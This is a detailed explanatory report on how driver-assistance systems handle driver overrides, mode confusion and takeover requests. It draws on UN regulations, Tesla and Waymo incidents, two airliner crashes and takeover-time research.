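Systems that switch off when the driver steers do need a threshold, and choosing it involves the two errors described earlier. All numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a fleet of cars records 1,000 accidental pushes on the wheel and 1,000 deliberate ones. Design L disengages as soon as torque reaches 1.5 Nm. Design H disengages only after torque reaches 3 Nm and stays there for another 0.3 seconds.

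Of the accidental pushes, 800 never reach 1.5 Nm, so neither design reacts. Another 150 peak between 1.5 and 3 Nm, and 40 are sharp knocks above 3 Nm that last less than 0.3 seconds. Design L disengages for all 190 of these, and design H for none. The last ten are sustained leans above 3 Nm, which cause both designs to disengage.

The deliberate pushes differ in how quickly the torque rises. An override counts as late here if the system takes more than 0.6 seconds to release control after the driver starts to push.

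| Deliberate push | Number | Time to release, design L | Time to release, design H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (15 Nm per second) | 900 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Gentle (5 Nm per second) | 80 | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Hesitant (2 Nm per second) | 20 | 0.75 s | 1.8 s |

Design L therefore produces 200 false disengagements and 20 late overrides, and design H produces 10 false disengagements and 100 late overrides. Moving from L to H avoids 190 false disengagements but adds 80 late overrides. The change reduces total harm only if a late override does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false disengagement.

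Every delay in design H includes the confirmation time of 0.3 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) travels 9 metres. At that speed, after a firm push, the car travels 3 metres before design L releases the steering and 15 metres before design H does.

The car may still respond to the driver over those metres, since a driver can push against the motor through a steering shaft. Drivers on real roads often seem to act while the system is still engaged. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed recordings of 6,206 takeovers from openpilot and factory-fitted assistance systems in which the car kept to its lane or followed another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. A test that starts timing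 at disengagement would miss the beginning of most of these interventions.

### Force, duration and attention in the UN rules

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Two of them cover overrides in detail.

UN Regulation 157 covers conditional mode in lane-keeping systems. Since an amendment took effect in January 2023, it has covered speeds of up to 130 km/h. The driver's steering input must override the system once it passes a "reasonable threshold" designed to prevent unintentional override. The manufacturer must specify a force and a duration for this threshold, and must vary it according to whether the driver is attentive. The regulation does not set the values, so the manufacturer chooses them and justifies them to the testing body that checks the car for approval.

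A driver counts as attentive if the car can confirm that they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head in a way that fits driving. Suppose drivers in the illustrative fleet are looking at the road during 95% of deliberate pushes but only 30% of accidental ones, whatever the type of push. A car that uses design L for drivers who are looking and design H for the rest would average 67 false disengagements and 24 late overrides. It would have a third of design L's false disengagements and almost none of design H's extra delay. A real camera would make mistakes, so its results would be somewhat worse.

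A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control, and pressing the accelerator may also override it. If either input is large enough to look intentional, the system must also issue a takeover request. It may switch off completely in response to a pedal only if the driver is holding the steering wheel. The off switch must also be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double or long press, and the car must make sure that the driver has hold of the steering when the system switches off.

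Regulation 157 also allows the system to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the imminent risk has passed. This is hard to reconcile with SAE International's classification, in which a Level 3 system disengages immediately on request. The delay makes sense if a startled driver grabs the wheel halfway through a swerve, but it is harder to justify if the system has misjudged the danger, because the driver must then wait for the same faulty perception system to detect that the danger is over.

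UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets separate rules for supervised mode and says the driver must be able to override the system at any time. The system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority, so manufacturers can build cars that resume steering afterwards.

The older UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that a driver be able to override lane-keeping assistance with a force of no more than 50 newtons. On a steering wheel with a 19-centimetre radius, that is 9.5 Nm, three times the level at which drivers already struggled, according to the studies behind the 2018 experiment. A car can therefore meet the legal limit and still feel hard to override.

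### A sleeping test driver, June 2018

The rule that links the pedals to a hand on the wheel addresses a failure that reportedly happened to Waymo. According to The Information, a technology news site, a test driver was alone in one of the company's self-driving minivans on a motorway near its California headquarters in June 2018. About an hour into the drive, he fell asleep and his foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software. The van sounded a bell and then announced by voice that it was in manual mode, but he did not wake. The van hit the central barrier, damaging a tyre and the bumper. No other vehicle was involved.

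According to the report, the software worked as designed. The setting suited an alert test driver, but with a sleeping driver it meant that a twitch of the foot left nobody steering the vehicle.

Regulation 157 did not apply to the test van in California, but its rules would have changed the outcome. Pressing the accelerator with no hand on the wheel would have triggered a takeover request while the system kept steering. If the driver had slept through that request for at least ten seconds, the system could have begun stopping the van. A higher accelerator threshold would have helped less, because a sleeping driver's leg can press hard.

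### When steering feels like a fight

A threshold also affects how drivers behave long before an emergency. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22-002) in April 2024, it found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer by hand, unlike the rival systems the agency had tested. If the driver pushed hard enough, Autosteer switched off. NHTSA concluded that this design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The rival systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it without any further action by the driver.

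A driver might want to move 30 centimetres to the left to give a lorry more room. If the system switches off when overridden, they have to push through the resistance, handle the small lurch when the motor disengages, and then press a button to restart the system. After a few attempts, many people would leave the car where it is. A driver who has stopped making small corrections is also less likely to have hands on the wheel when a large one is necessary. NHTSA's comparison of the designs is solid evidence of how the cars differed. Its conclusion that switching off discourages drivers from steering is a reasonable judgement, but the agency did not measure how much less they steered.

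The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, addressed the same concern in its first ratings of partly automated systems, in March 2024. One criterion is that lane centring must not discourage the driver from steering. Others cover how systems monitor the driver's gaze and hands, and whether cruise control restarts by itself after a long stop. Of the 14 systems rated, one was "acceptable", two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". Each grade combines all the criteria, so a "poor" grade does not show that a system discourages steering.

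Engineers can make steering cooperative in two ways. Super Cruise pauses its steering assistance while the driver steers, then resumes. Other systems keep assisting, so the two torques add up and the car moves to where the driver pushes it. Blending the torques handles accidental input best. If the car mistakes a resting elbow for a steering input, it drifts a little within the lane and the assistance pulls it back, whereas a system that switches off would leave nobody steering. In the earlier inequality, blending reduces *A*, the harm from accepting a bad input, so engineers can let the car respond to lighter pushes.

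Resuming can also be dangerous. If a driver steers around debris that the system has not detected and then relaxes their grip too early, the system will steer back towards the middle of the lane, where the debris is. A short delay before resuming, or a check that the driver has stopped pushing the wheel and is looking ahead, would reduce this risk. Drivers also need to know whether the system has resumed.

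Since 2024, Tesla has shifted most attention monitoring to a cabin camera, and the car prompts drivers to tug the wheel only when the camera has a poor view. Drivers therefore have less need to push against the steering to show they are paying attention. Steering by hand still switches FSD off. In its manual for the Netherlands, Tesla warns that the turn signal may not cancel a lane change that has already begun, and directs drivers to use the wheel or other controls instead. A driver who wants to stop one manoeuvre may therefore have to switch off the whole system.

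A newer feature could also discourage drivers from stepping in. According to Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics*, a copy of the notes for a Tesla update of 23 September 2026, drivers can now see how far they have travelled without an intervention, and the app shows their longest "intervention-free streak". Taking over does not count as improper use, according to Tesla's US manual, but a streak still gives drivers a small reason to hesitate before ending it. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether streaks make drivers hesitate.

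### When the car steers against its driver

In the same month, Tesla introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, which lets FSD override the driver by switching on while a person is driving by hand. *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving to avoid a collision* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Tesla's announcement of 4 September that FSD could now activate when a collision was imminent and automatic emergency braking "may not be enough". FSD might also engage if the driver was heavily distracted or had switched it off by accident.

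The last of these cases is the false disengagement from the threshold example. A driver reaches towards the back seat, a shoulder turns the wheel, and FSD switches off with nobody watching the road. IT之家's *特斯拉推送FSD v14.3.9监督版* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a slight steering correction that switches FSD off at the most dangerous moment. Designers can also ease the trade-off by having the car re-engage FSD after some accidental disengagements, while keeping the threshold low so that deliberate overrides take effect quickly. This works only if the car can distinguish accidental disengagements from deliberate ones, because otherwise it takes control back from a driver who meant to override it.

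Tesla narrowed its description of the feature within three weeks. The first release notes, which a forum user reposted in eastexsteve (2026), *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, gave two scenarios: an imminent frontal collision that braking alone might not avoid, and an inattentive driver *or* an unintentional disengagement. In the notes of 23 September, which Tessie reproduces, the frontal collision is gone, and the feature can engage when the driver is inattentive *and* FSD may have been switched off unintentionally. If the software matches the wording, a driver who is watching the road should no longer trigger it. Tesla does not explain the change in the notes.

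The evasion is reportedly much harder to override than FSD. Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) describes the first version, relying on details from another site, Not a Tesla App. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator has no effect, and the brake slows the car further without cancelling the evasion. The driver can cancel it only by steering forcefully against the car. Tesla's ordinary emergency braking is far easier to override. According to Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, the driver can stop it by turning the wheel sharply, pressing and releasing the brake, or accelerating hard.

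One argument for the higher threshold is that a distracted driver who looks up in the middle of a swerve is likely to stamp on a pedal or grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. Letting the brake add deceleration without ending the steering is a sensible compromise, since it respects part of the driver's request. According to Notebookcheck, the first version could also act only on divided highways, at speeds below 85 mph, and with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

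The main objection concerns false alarms. A car that brakes for nothing frightens its occupants and may be hit from behind. Electrek points out that steering in response to a false alarm carries a different level of risk, because the car may swerve into an occupied lane. Tesla has not published how often it expects the system to intervene or how it deals with false alarms.

Emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver needs an evasion once in 100,000 hours of manual driving and the system falsely detects a need once in 50,000 hours. Two out of three activations would then be mistakes. Requiring both inattention and a recent accidental disengagement limits false alarms to occasional periods of a few seconds, rather than all manual driving. But it also prevents the feature from helping an attentive driver when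 the car ahead stops too suddenly for braking to prevent a crash, which was the first use Tesla announced for it.

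## Do people know which mode the car is in?

After an accidental disengagement, a driver may still believe that the car is steering, and the danger depends on how soon they notice. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what that mode requires of them. *Adaptive automation*, an experiment in which a car took over from distracted drivers, defines it more narrowly, as believing that the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review, also includes uncertainty about which automated mode is on. This uncertainty matters more as cars gain modes.

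### Three mistaken beliefs

The simplest mistake is to believe that the car is driving itself when it is not. At 60 miles an hour, a car pointing one degree off the direction of its lane moves sideways at about half a metre per second. If it has 0.9 metres to spare, it crosses the line in about two seconds.

A driver can also know that the automation is on but wrongly believe that nobody has to supervise it. Someone who mistakes a supervised system for a conditional one may start reading messages. The dashboard accurately shows that the system is on, so looking at it will not reveal the mistake. This differs from overtrust, in which a driver knows they must watch the road but does not expect to have to intervene.

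Finally, a driver can fail to notice that only one function has switched off. Older Teslas, for example, could stop steering but keep cruise control on, and a driver who felt the car holding its speed could wrongly conclude that it was still steering.

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated cars, divides mode awareness into knowing how the automation works and knowing what state it is in at a given moment. Drivers who wrongly think the car is steering, or who miss a partial switch-off, don't know its current state. A brighter "on" light will not help drivers who think supervision is optional, because they misunderstand how the automation works.

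### Why several modes in one car make it worse

If a car has *n* modes, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to mistake one mode for another. A car with only manual driving and supervised mode allows two such mistakes. Adding conditional and fully autonomous modes raises the number to 12. In six of those, the person expects the system to do more than it will, compared with one in the simpler car. The other six are safer but can still cause trouble. A passenger who thinks they are supervising a fully autonomous car may pull at a locked wheel, get no response and panic.

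Drivers have few cues in the car to tell the modes apart. The seat, wheel and view are the same, and the car keeps its lane and distance in the same way. If a supervised system handles 999 of every 1,000 kilometres without help and a conditional system handles all 1,000, then by Bayes' rule, 100 smooth kilometres should raise a driver's odds that the car is in conditional mode by only about 10%. Even that small shift is in the dangerous direction. Drivers therefore learn almost nothing about their duty from ordinary driving, and have to rely on the display or their memory of what they selected.

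Tesla's plan to limit unsupervised driving in customers' cars to its robotaxi zones could create this problem within a single trip. If an owner could ride across the edge of a zone without stopping, their role would change from passenger to driver without any visible sign.

### Eastern Air Lines 401: a light that went out

Airline pilots faced these problems decades before drivers did. On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light showing that the nose wheel had locked into place did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and began working on the light. Minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people aboard died.

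The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes the autopilot's two main settings. In command mode, it followed the heading, altitude or route that the crew had selected. In control wheel steering, it held the angle of the aircraft's nose and wings, which a pilot could change with light pressure on the controls. Altitude hold could run in either setting, but a firm enough push or pull on the control column released it, and the autopilot then held only the angle of the nose. The engagement lever stayed where it was, so no disconnection warning had to appear. The only signs of the change were a light going out above the instrument panel and an indication disappearing from each pilot's display.

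The flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before impact, just as the captain told the flight engineer to go below and check the nose wheel. The NTSB called it "conceivable" that the captain had accidentally pushed the column while turning to speak. The aircraft lost 100 feet before a pilot corrected it, and the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. Reduced engine power and small column inputs, which the NTSB attributed to the crew, later started a descent that altitude hold would have countered. Seconds before impact, the first officer asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?"

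The captain's push is an inference, and the official probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments while the faulty light preoccupied them. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew that believes the autopilot is holding the altitude has less reason to check it. The crew also had little experience with control wheel steering, because Eastern's policy required pilots to use command mode. The NTSB found that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering.

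The investigators also found that the two pilots' displays could show different modes. One of the autopilot's two pitch computers released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and the other at 20. If the first computer was in use, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have released altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed it as active. The NTSB believed the crew was using the second computer, so it did not consider the mismatch critical to the crash.

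### Aeroflot 593: half an autopilot

On 22 March 1994 an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong crashed, killing all 75 people aboard. The autopilot was on when one of the captains let his 15-year-old son sit in the left pilot's seat. The captain turned the aircraft with the autopilot's heading knob while the boy held the wheel as if he were flying. The co-pilot was holding the other wheel.

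The co-pilot and the boy resisted the autopilot as it moved to level the wings. When the total force on the two wheels reached 11–13 kilograms, a safety mechanism disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces that roll an aircraft. According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), the rest of the autopilot stayed engaged and kept holding altitude. No light or sound signaled the change, and the instruments still showed the mode the captain had selected. The aircraft's manual gave a higher release force, 15–17 kilograms. A pilot holding one wheel alone would have felt the release, but here two people shared the force, and the co-pilot could attribute any change to the boy.

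The aircraft began to roll to the right, too gently for anyone to feel. The boy noticed first, about ten seconds after the disconnection, and asked why it was turning. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested that the aircraft was entering a holding pattern, and the crew agreed. They still assumed that the autopilot was steering, so they misread a clear sign that it was not. By the time the co-pilot acted, the bank had passed 60 degrees.

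The part of the autopilot that was still working made things worse by raising the nose to hold altitude as the bank steepened, which brought the wings closer to a stall. A car with cruise control on and lane centring off could similarly accelerate back to its set speed as it enters a bend with nobody steering.

The Russian Ministry of Transport blamed the captain first, for letting his son handle the controls. It also concluded that a warning could have alerted the crew in time, and recommended working with the aircraft's designers to stop the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without warning.

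The report also cites research in which pilots needed at least three seconds to readjust to their instruments after a brief distraction and 10 to 11 seconds after a long one. Those figures do not apply directly to driving, since looking up at a road is easier than reading a panel of dials. But a drifting car can leave its lane in two seconds, while the L-1011 hit the ground nearly five minutes after the jolt.

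### What pilots need to know about a mode

Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation. They titled one chapter of their report to NASA "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Researchers use "mode awareness" to mean knowing both what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods argued that each added mode gives the operator more to keep track of, and that this leads to new kinds of error if the design does not help the operator do so.

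*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists three forms of the problem: operators misidentify the current mode, do not understand how it behaves, or cannot predict what comes next. The Eastern crew probably had all three. Sarter's later review, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, names poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main causes.

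Mode errors also depend on the machine. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, points out that such an error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in each mode. A dual-mode vehicle with a lockout is designed to respond this way.

Experience should help, and *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* cites research in which people's mental models of a system became more accurate the more they used it. But most trips are uneventful, so drivers may learn how a mode behaves when everything works and still know little about its limits.

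### What researchers have found in cars

Mode confusion happens on real roads even when a car has only one automated driving mode. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, researchers recorded the conversations of groups riding in a Tesla Model X. When the experimenter asked one driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver said they had thought it was already on, and then remembered switching it off. Eight of the 18 groups discussed problems with the automation's design, in a total of 17 conversations, and mode confusion was one of those problems.

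That 44% is not an error rate, because it includes complaints about other features and leaves out drivers who were confused but said nothing. The researchers also suspected that passengers added to the confusion by distracting the driver. Earlier studies of Tesla drivers had also found mode confusion and offered different explanations. Endsley blamed the lack of noticeable audio warnings, while Banks and colleagues suggested that Autopilot directs drivers' attention to the road and away from the controls.

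*Adaptive automation* tested a harder case by having the car itself switch control between the driver and the system in two of the conditions. Drivers had to change a CD at set moments, as a stand-in for texting or searching through a bag. A status bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether the automation was on, but drivers had difficulty telling whether it had taken control because they were looking at the CD. The researchers point to multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere more when both need the same sense. A sound or a vibration would not have required drivers to look away from the CD.

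More recent work has focused on testing for these mistakes. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, use a desktop steering wheel and pedals to simulate a highly automated car changing lanes on a motorway with missing lane markings. Following an international safety standard, they separate false recognition, where a driver misperceives the situation, from misjudgement, where the driver chooses the wrong action. Their interface combines a sound with a visual message, and the driver takes over by pressing a button. They demonstrate the method but report no results from a group of drivers, leaving the evaluation to future work.

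None of these studies measures how often people mistake one automated mode for another in a car that offers several. Designers of dual-mode vehicles need that number because even rare errors add up. If each of Tesla's 1.7 million paying users changed mode twice a day, a hypothetical error rate of one in 10,000 changes would produce 340 cases of mode confusion every day.

A good experiment would stop drivers at unpredictable moments, hide the display, and ask which mode the car was in and what they had to do. It would need both questions because a driver can name the mode correctly but be wrong about what they have to do. Being asked would make drivers check the display more often, so their later answers would probably be more accurate than in normal driving.

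### Fewer modes and a deliberate change

Removing conditional mode from a car with all four modes halves the number of possible mix-ups, from 12 to six. It also makes the person's duties clearer, because they are either a driver who must watch the road or a passenger who does not have to. However, drivers lose a mode that is useful on roads where the car could drive itself but could not handle every failure.

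Designers can also reduce confusion by making each transition consistent, though this can add complexity. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* describes how Lee and colleagues redesigned a cruise control display and tested it with drivers in a simulated environment. They found that a clear display mattered as much as a correct and compact mental model. But to remove the confusing transitions, they split some modes into separate ones, which complicated the interface.

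A deliberate two-step change, like the enable and engage buttons in Uber's patent, makes it hard to enter a mode by accident and gives the driver a clear memory of the change. Two steps would have done little to help either aircraft's crew, because both crews had engaged the autopilot on purpose and missed a later mode change caused by force on the controls. Requiring two steps to leave supervised mode would slow down real overrides, so leaving has to stay quick and the car needs to make the mode change obvious.

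### Lights, sounds and the position of the wheel

Eastern 401 shows why a missing light makes a poor signal. The crew could not tell whether the nose wheel had failed to lock or the light had failed, and investigators found that both bulbs in the light had burned out. When altitude hold released, the only sign was again lights going out, and nobody noticed. A car should therefore have a positive signal for every mode, including manual driving. Super Cruise does part of this with the light bar on the steering wheel.

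The signal should also show what is controlling the car. On Aeroflot 593, the instruments kept showing the mode the captain had selected even after the autopilot had stopped controlling the roll. The Russian report quotes an International Civil Aviation Organization guideline that advises showing separately when a mode is armed and when it is operating. In a car, the steering indicator could take its signal from the steering motor, and the speed-control indicator from the brakes and accelerator. The driver could then see when only part of the automation had switched off.

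Sound reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, but a single short sound is easy to miss. As Eastern 401 descended through 1,750 feet, a half-second chord sounded in the cockpit and the crew did not react. Eastern had set up its aircraft so that the accompanying amber light did not flash at low altitude. Repeating an alert until someone responds can block a more urgent one. On Aeroflot 593, the warnings for altitude and for the autopilot's eventual disconnection took priority over the stall warning, which sounded for only four seconds. In a car, a collision warning should take priority over a repeated mode alert.

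The position of the steering wheel may be the clearest sign of the car's mode. When a folding wheel like Tensor's is stowed, even a first-time passenger can see that they are not driving. But the wheel's position doesn't distinguish supervised from conditional mode, because the driver needs the wheel within reach in both.

### Asking the driver to confirm

A car can prompt the driver to acknowledge a mode change, for example by pressing a button under the words "You must watch the road". Unlike status lights, this addresses the belief that supervision is unnecessary. It probably works best the first few times, since people who see the same message every morning tend to press the button without reading it.

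A driver's behaviour is better evidence of which mode they think is active. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of accessibility in automated vehicles, describes using older drivers' gaze to infer this. A driver who reads for 20 seconds in supervised mode is acting as though the car were in conditional mode. Camera footage cannot show whether that driver is confused or careless, but the car should remind them to watch the road either way. The same review warns that steering wheel sensors do not reliably show whether a driver is engaged.

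### Names that match the driver's duty

A system's name influences what people expect of it before they first switch it on. In October 2026 Tesla began calling FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site. Tesla made the change to help win approval in Europe, according to *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) links the change to Germany's complaint that the old name was misleading. *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026) reports that the complaint came from the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, and that nobody had confirmed any change to the software.

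Other regulators had raised the same concern. When the Dutch authorities approved the system in April 2026, they said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". California's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened in 2025 to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing. The department backed down after Tesla took steps including phasing out the Autopilot name and specifying when FSD needs supervision, Claims Journal reports.

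"Assisted Driving" describes the driver's duty better because it implies that a person is driving. Whether the name changes behaviour is unknown. Comparing European and American drivers would not answer this, because the Dutch regulator approved a more restrictive version than the one Tesla sells in the United States. A fairer test would give new users the same car under different names and ask what they think they can do while the system is on. A better name also would not show drivers whether the system is on.

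The wording will matter more if Tesla offers supervised and unsupervised driving in the same car. If both modes keep the name "Full Self-Driving" in the United States, their names will differ only by the word in brackets, even though drivers must watch the road in one mode and may sleep in the other.

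## How well do drivers take over when the car asks?

In conditional mode, the fallback-ready user may have been reading for half an hour when a takeover request arrives, and must then turn their attention back to the road. Researchers have timed how long drivers take to respond in well over a hundred experiments, with results from under one second to nearly half a minute. Much of the variation depends on how urgent the situation is and when the researchers stop timing.

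### From the alert to a steady car

A takeover starts when the driver notices the alert. They look up at the road, put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, and work out what is happening around them. Then they choose an action, begin it, and bring the car under stable control. These steps overlap, so the driver's hands can reach the wheel while their eyes are still searching for the problem.

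In simulators, with a crash a few seconds ahead, drivers typically first look at the road within a second, then touch the wheel within two. But touching the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get ready to move the controls hardly changed from one situation to another. Because this time is about the same in easy and hard situations, it is a poor measure of whether the driver has understood the scene.

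Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify this input as a turn of the steering wheel of more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal of more than 10% of its travel. Even then, the driver may not have full control. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

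Drivers who react quickly can still leave small safety margins, brake abruptly or make large sideways movements, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), which studies smells and sounds as alerts. Newer experiments such as *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore measure the quality of the takeover as well as reaction time. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure quality. Some treat a large gap to the obstacle as a sign of a good takeover, although drivers often achieve it by braking hard, which is uncomfortable.

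### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an early and influential experiment on how much warning drivers need. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The drivers worked on a visual search task on a screen, and had been told that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved away, revealing a crash in their lane, and the takeover alert sounded. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crash when they heard it, and the other half were seven seconds away. Another group encountered the same crash while driving manually, with no alert.

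| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First conscious braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First conscious steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

All the figures are group averages. Drivers with two more seconds of warning took at least one second longer to act, so they gained at most one second for the manoeuvre. Those who had been using the automation also handled the car two to three times as roughly as those who had been driving. Few looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues warn that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision.

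The difference from manual driving is large enough to take seriously, even though the groups were small (28 drivers in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one, after exclusions). The evidence that seven seconds of warning is better than five is weaker, because peak acceleration did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the five-second and seven-second groups. Liang and colleagues report that later experiments still commonly used seven seconds, and that Gold's drivers understood the situation poorly even with that much warning.

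### An average of 2.7 seconds and a driver who took 26

The most cited average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. This is the mean of 520 group averages, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had little reason to hurry.

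At least 295 of the 520 averages came from highly urgent situations, in which a collision was at most eight seconds away or the researchers had told participants to react as fast as possible. Those averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The overall average therefore mostly reflects responses to urgent situations.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied more ordinary takeovers, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit. Their 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, sat in a simulator at 70 mph and either watched the system or read a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car asked them to resume control or offered to take it back. Individual takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and the slowest was by a driver who wasn't reading. According to *Drivers Slower to Take Over in Automated Cars*, a news report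 on the study, the median was 6.06 seconds for drivers who were reading and 4.56 seconds for those who weren't.

The 25.7 seconds is good evidence about routine handovers, but it does not show that a driver needs that long in an emergency. The researchers had told participants to take over only when they felt it was safe, and timed them until they pressed a button on a touchscreen, so the result reflects when drivers chose to take over as well as how fast they could. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that giving drivers seven seconds' notice, a figure taken from research on emergencies, could make them swerve or brake harshly when nothing is wrong.

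Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. Holding a phone or tablet delayed the takeover by 1.33 seconds on average, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an audible alert than to a visual one, though few studies tested this. They were also a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. An owner who rarely gets an alert may respond more as drivers did at their first takeover, so experiments that repeat the alert every minute probably make drivers look quicker than they would be in ordinary use.

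### Sleep, long rides and real roads

In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues found, drivers who had their eyes closed before the alert took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than drivers who stayed alert. But these participants were not necessarily asleep. A sleeping driver may miss the alert and is likely to be groggy after waking, so 1.19 seconds is a poor guide to how much longer they would need.

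Long, dull rides can make people sleepy even when they are trying to stay alert. For this reason, the experiment with smells and sounds included 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving and checked how sleepy participants felt. Although 20 minutes is long for a laboratory test, it is short for a motorway journey. Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness and time spent in automated driving out of their analysis because so many studies had not recorded them. Their average can't be used to judge how well someone takes over after two hours.

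Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, tested how far simulator results carry over to the road by comparing the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The longest times were 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds on the road.

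Real danger probably explains part of the difference, but the two tests differed in other ways. The Tesla drivers had extra training, had a safety driver beside them, and could switch off the automation with a stalk, the brake or the wheel instead of a touchscreen. They were also supervising the car, so their times do not show how quickly someone reading a book would respond.

Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times and conclude that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, though not for predicting exact times. The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because they sorted both lists from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with most drivers quick and a few very slow. A designer can reasonably assume that holding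 a phone slows drivers on the road as it does in a simulator, but not that the delay will be exactly 1.33 seconds.

Company records show even shorter takeover times. Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers over 272 events, and Liang and colleagues calculate 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. Test drivers are paid to expect failures, so their times don't indicate how quickly a car owner will take over.

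### Why the slow drivers matter most

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second.

| Time | Where it comes from | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Average in Zhang and colleagues | 98 m |
| 10 s | Usual minimum wait before an automatic stop under UN Regulation 157 | 361 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 928 m |

A car that allowed only the average time would reach its limit before a large share of drivers had acted. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so the average gives little idea of how late the slowest drivers are. Zhang and colleagues found that factors that raised a group's average also tended to widen its spread (the correlation was 0.82). A phone or a dull road may therefore delay the slowest drivers by much more than the typical one. In their 2020 presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens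 and Zhang describe collisions as the outliers in the distribution.

Eriksson and colleagues recommend designing for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as engineers do when they size a seat. That would be a clear improvement but would still leave many late takeovers. If 100,000 cars each handed over control twice a day, a lead time that suited 95% of takeovers would be too short for 10,000 a day.

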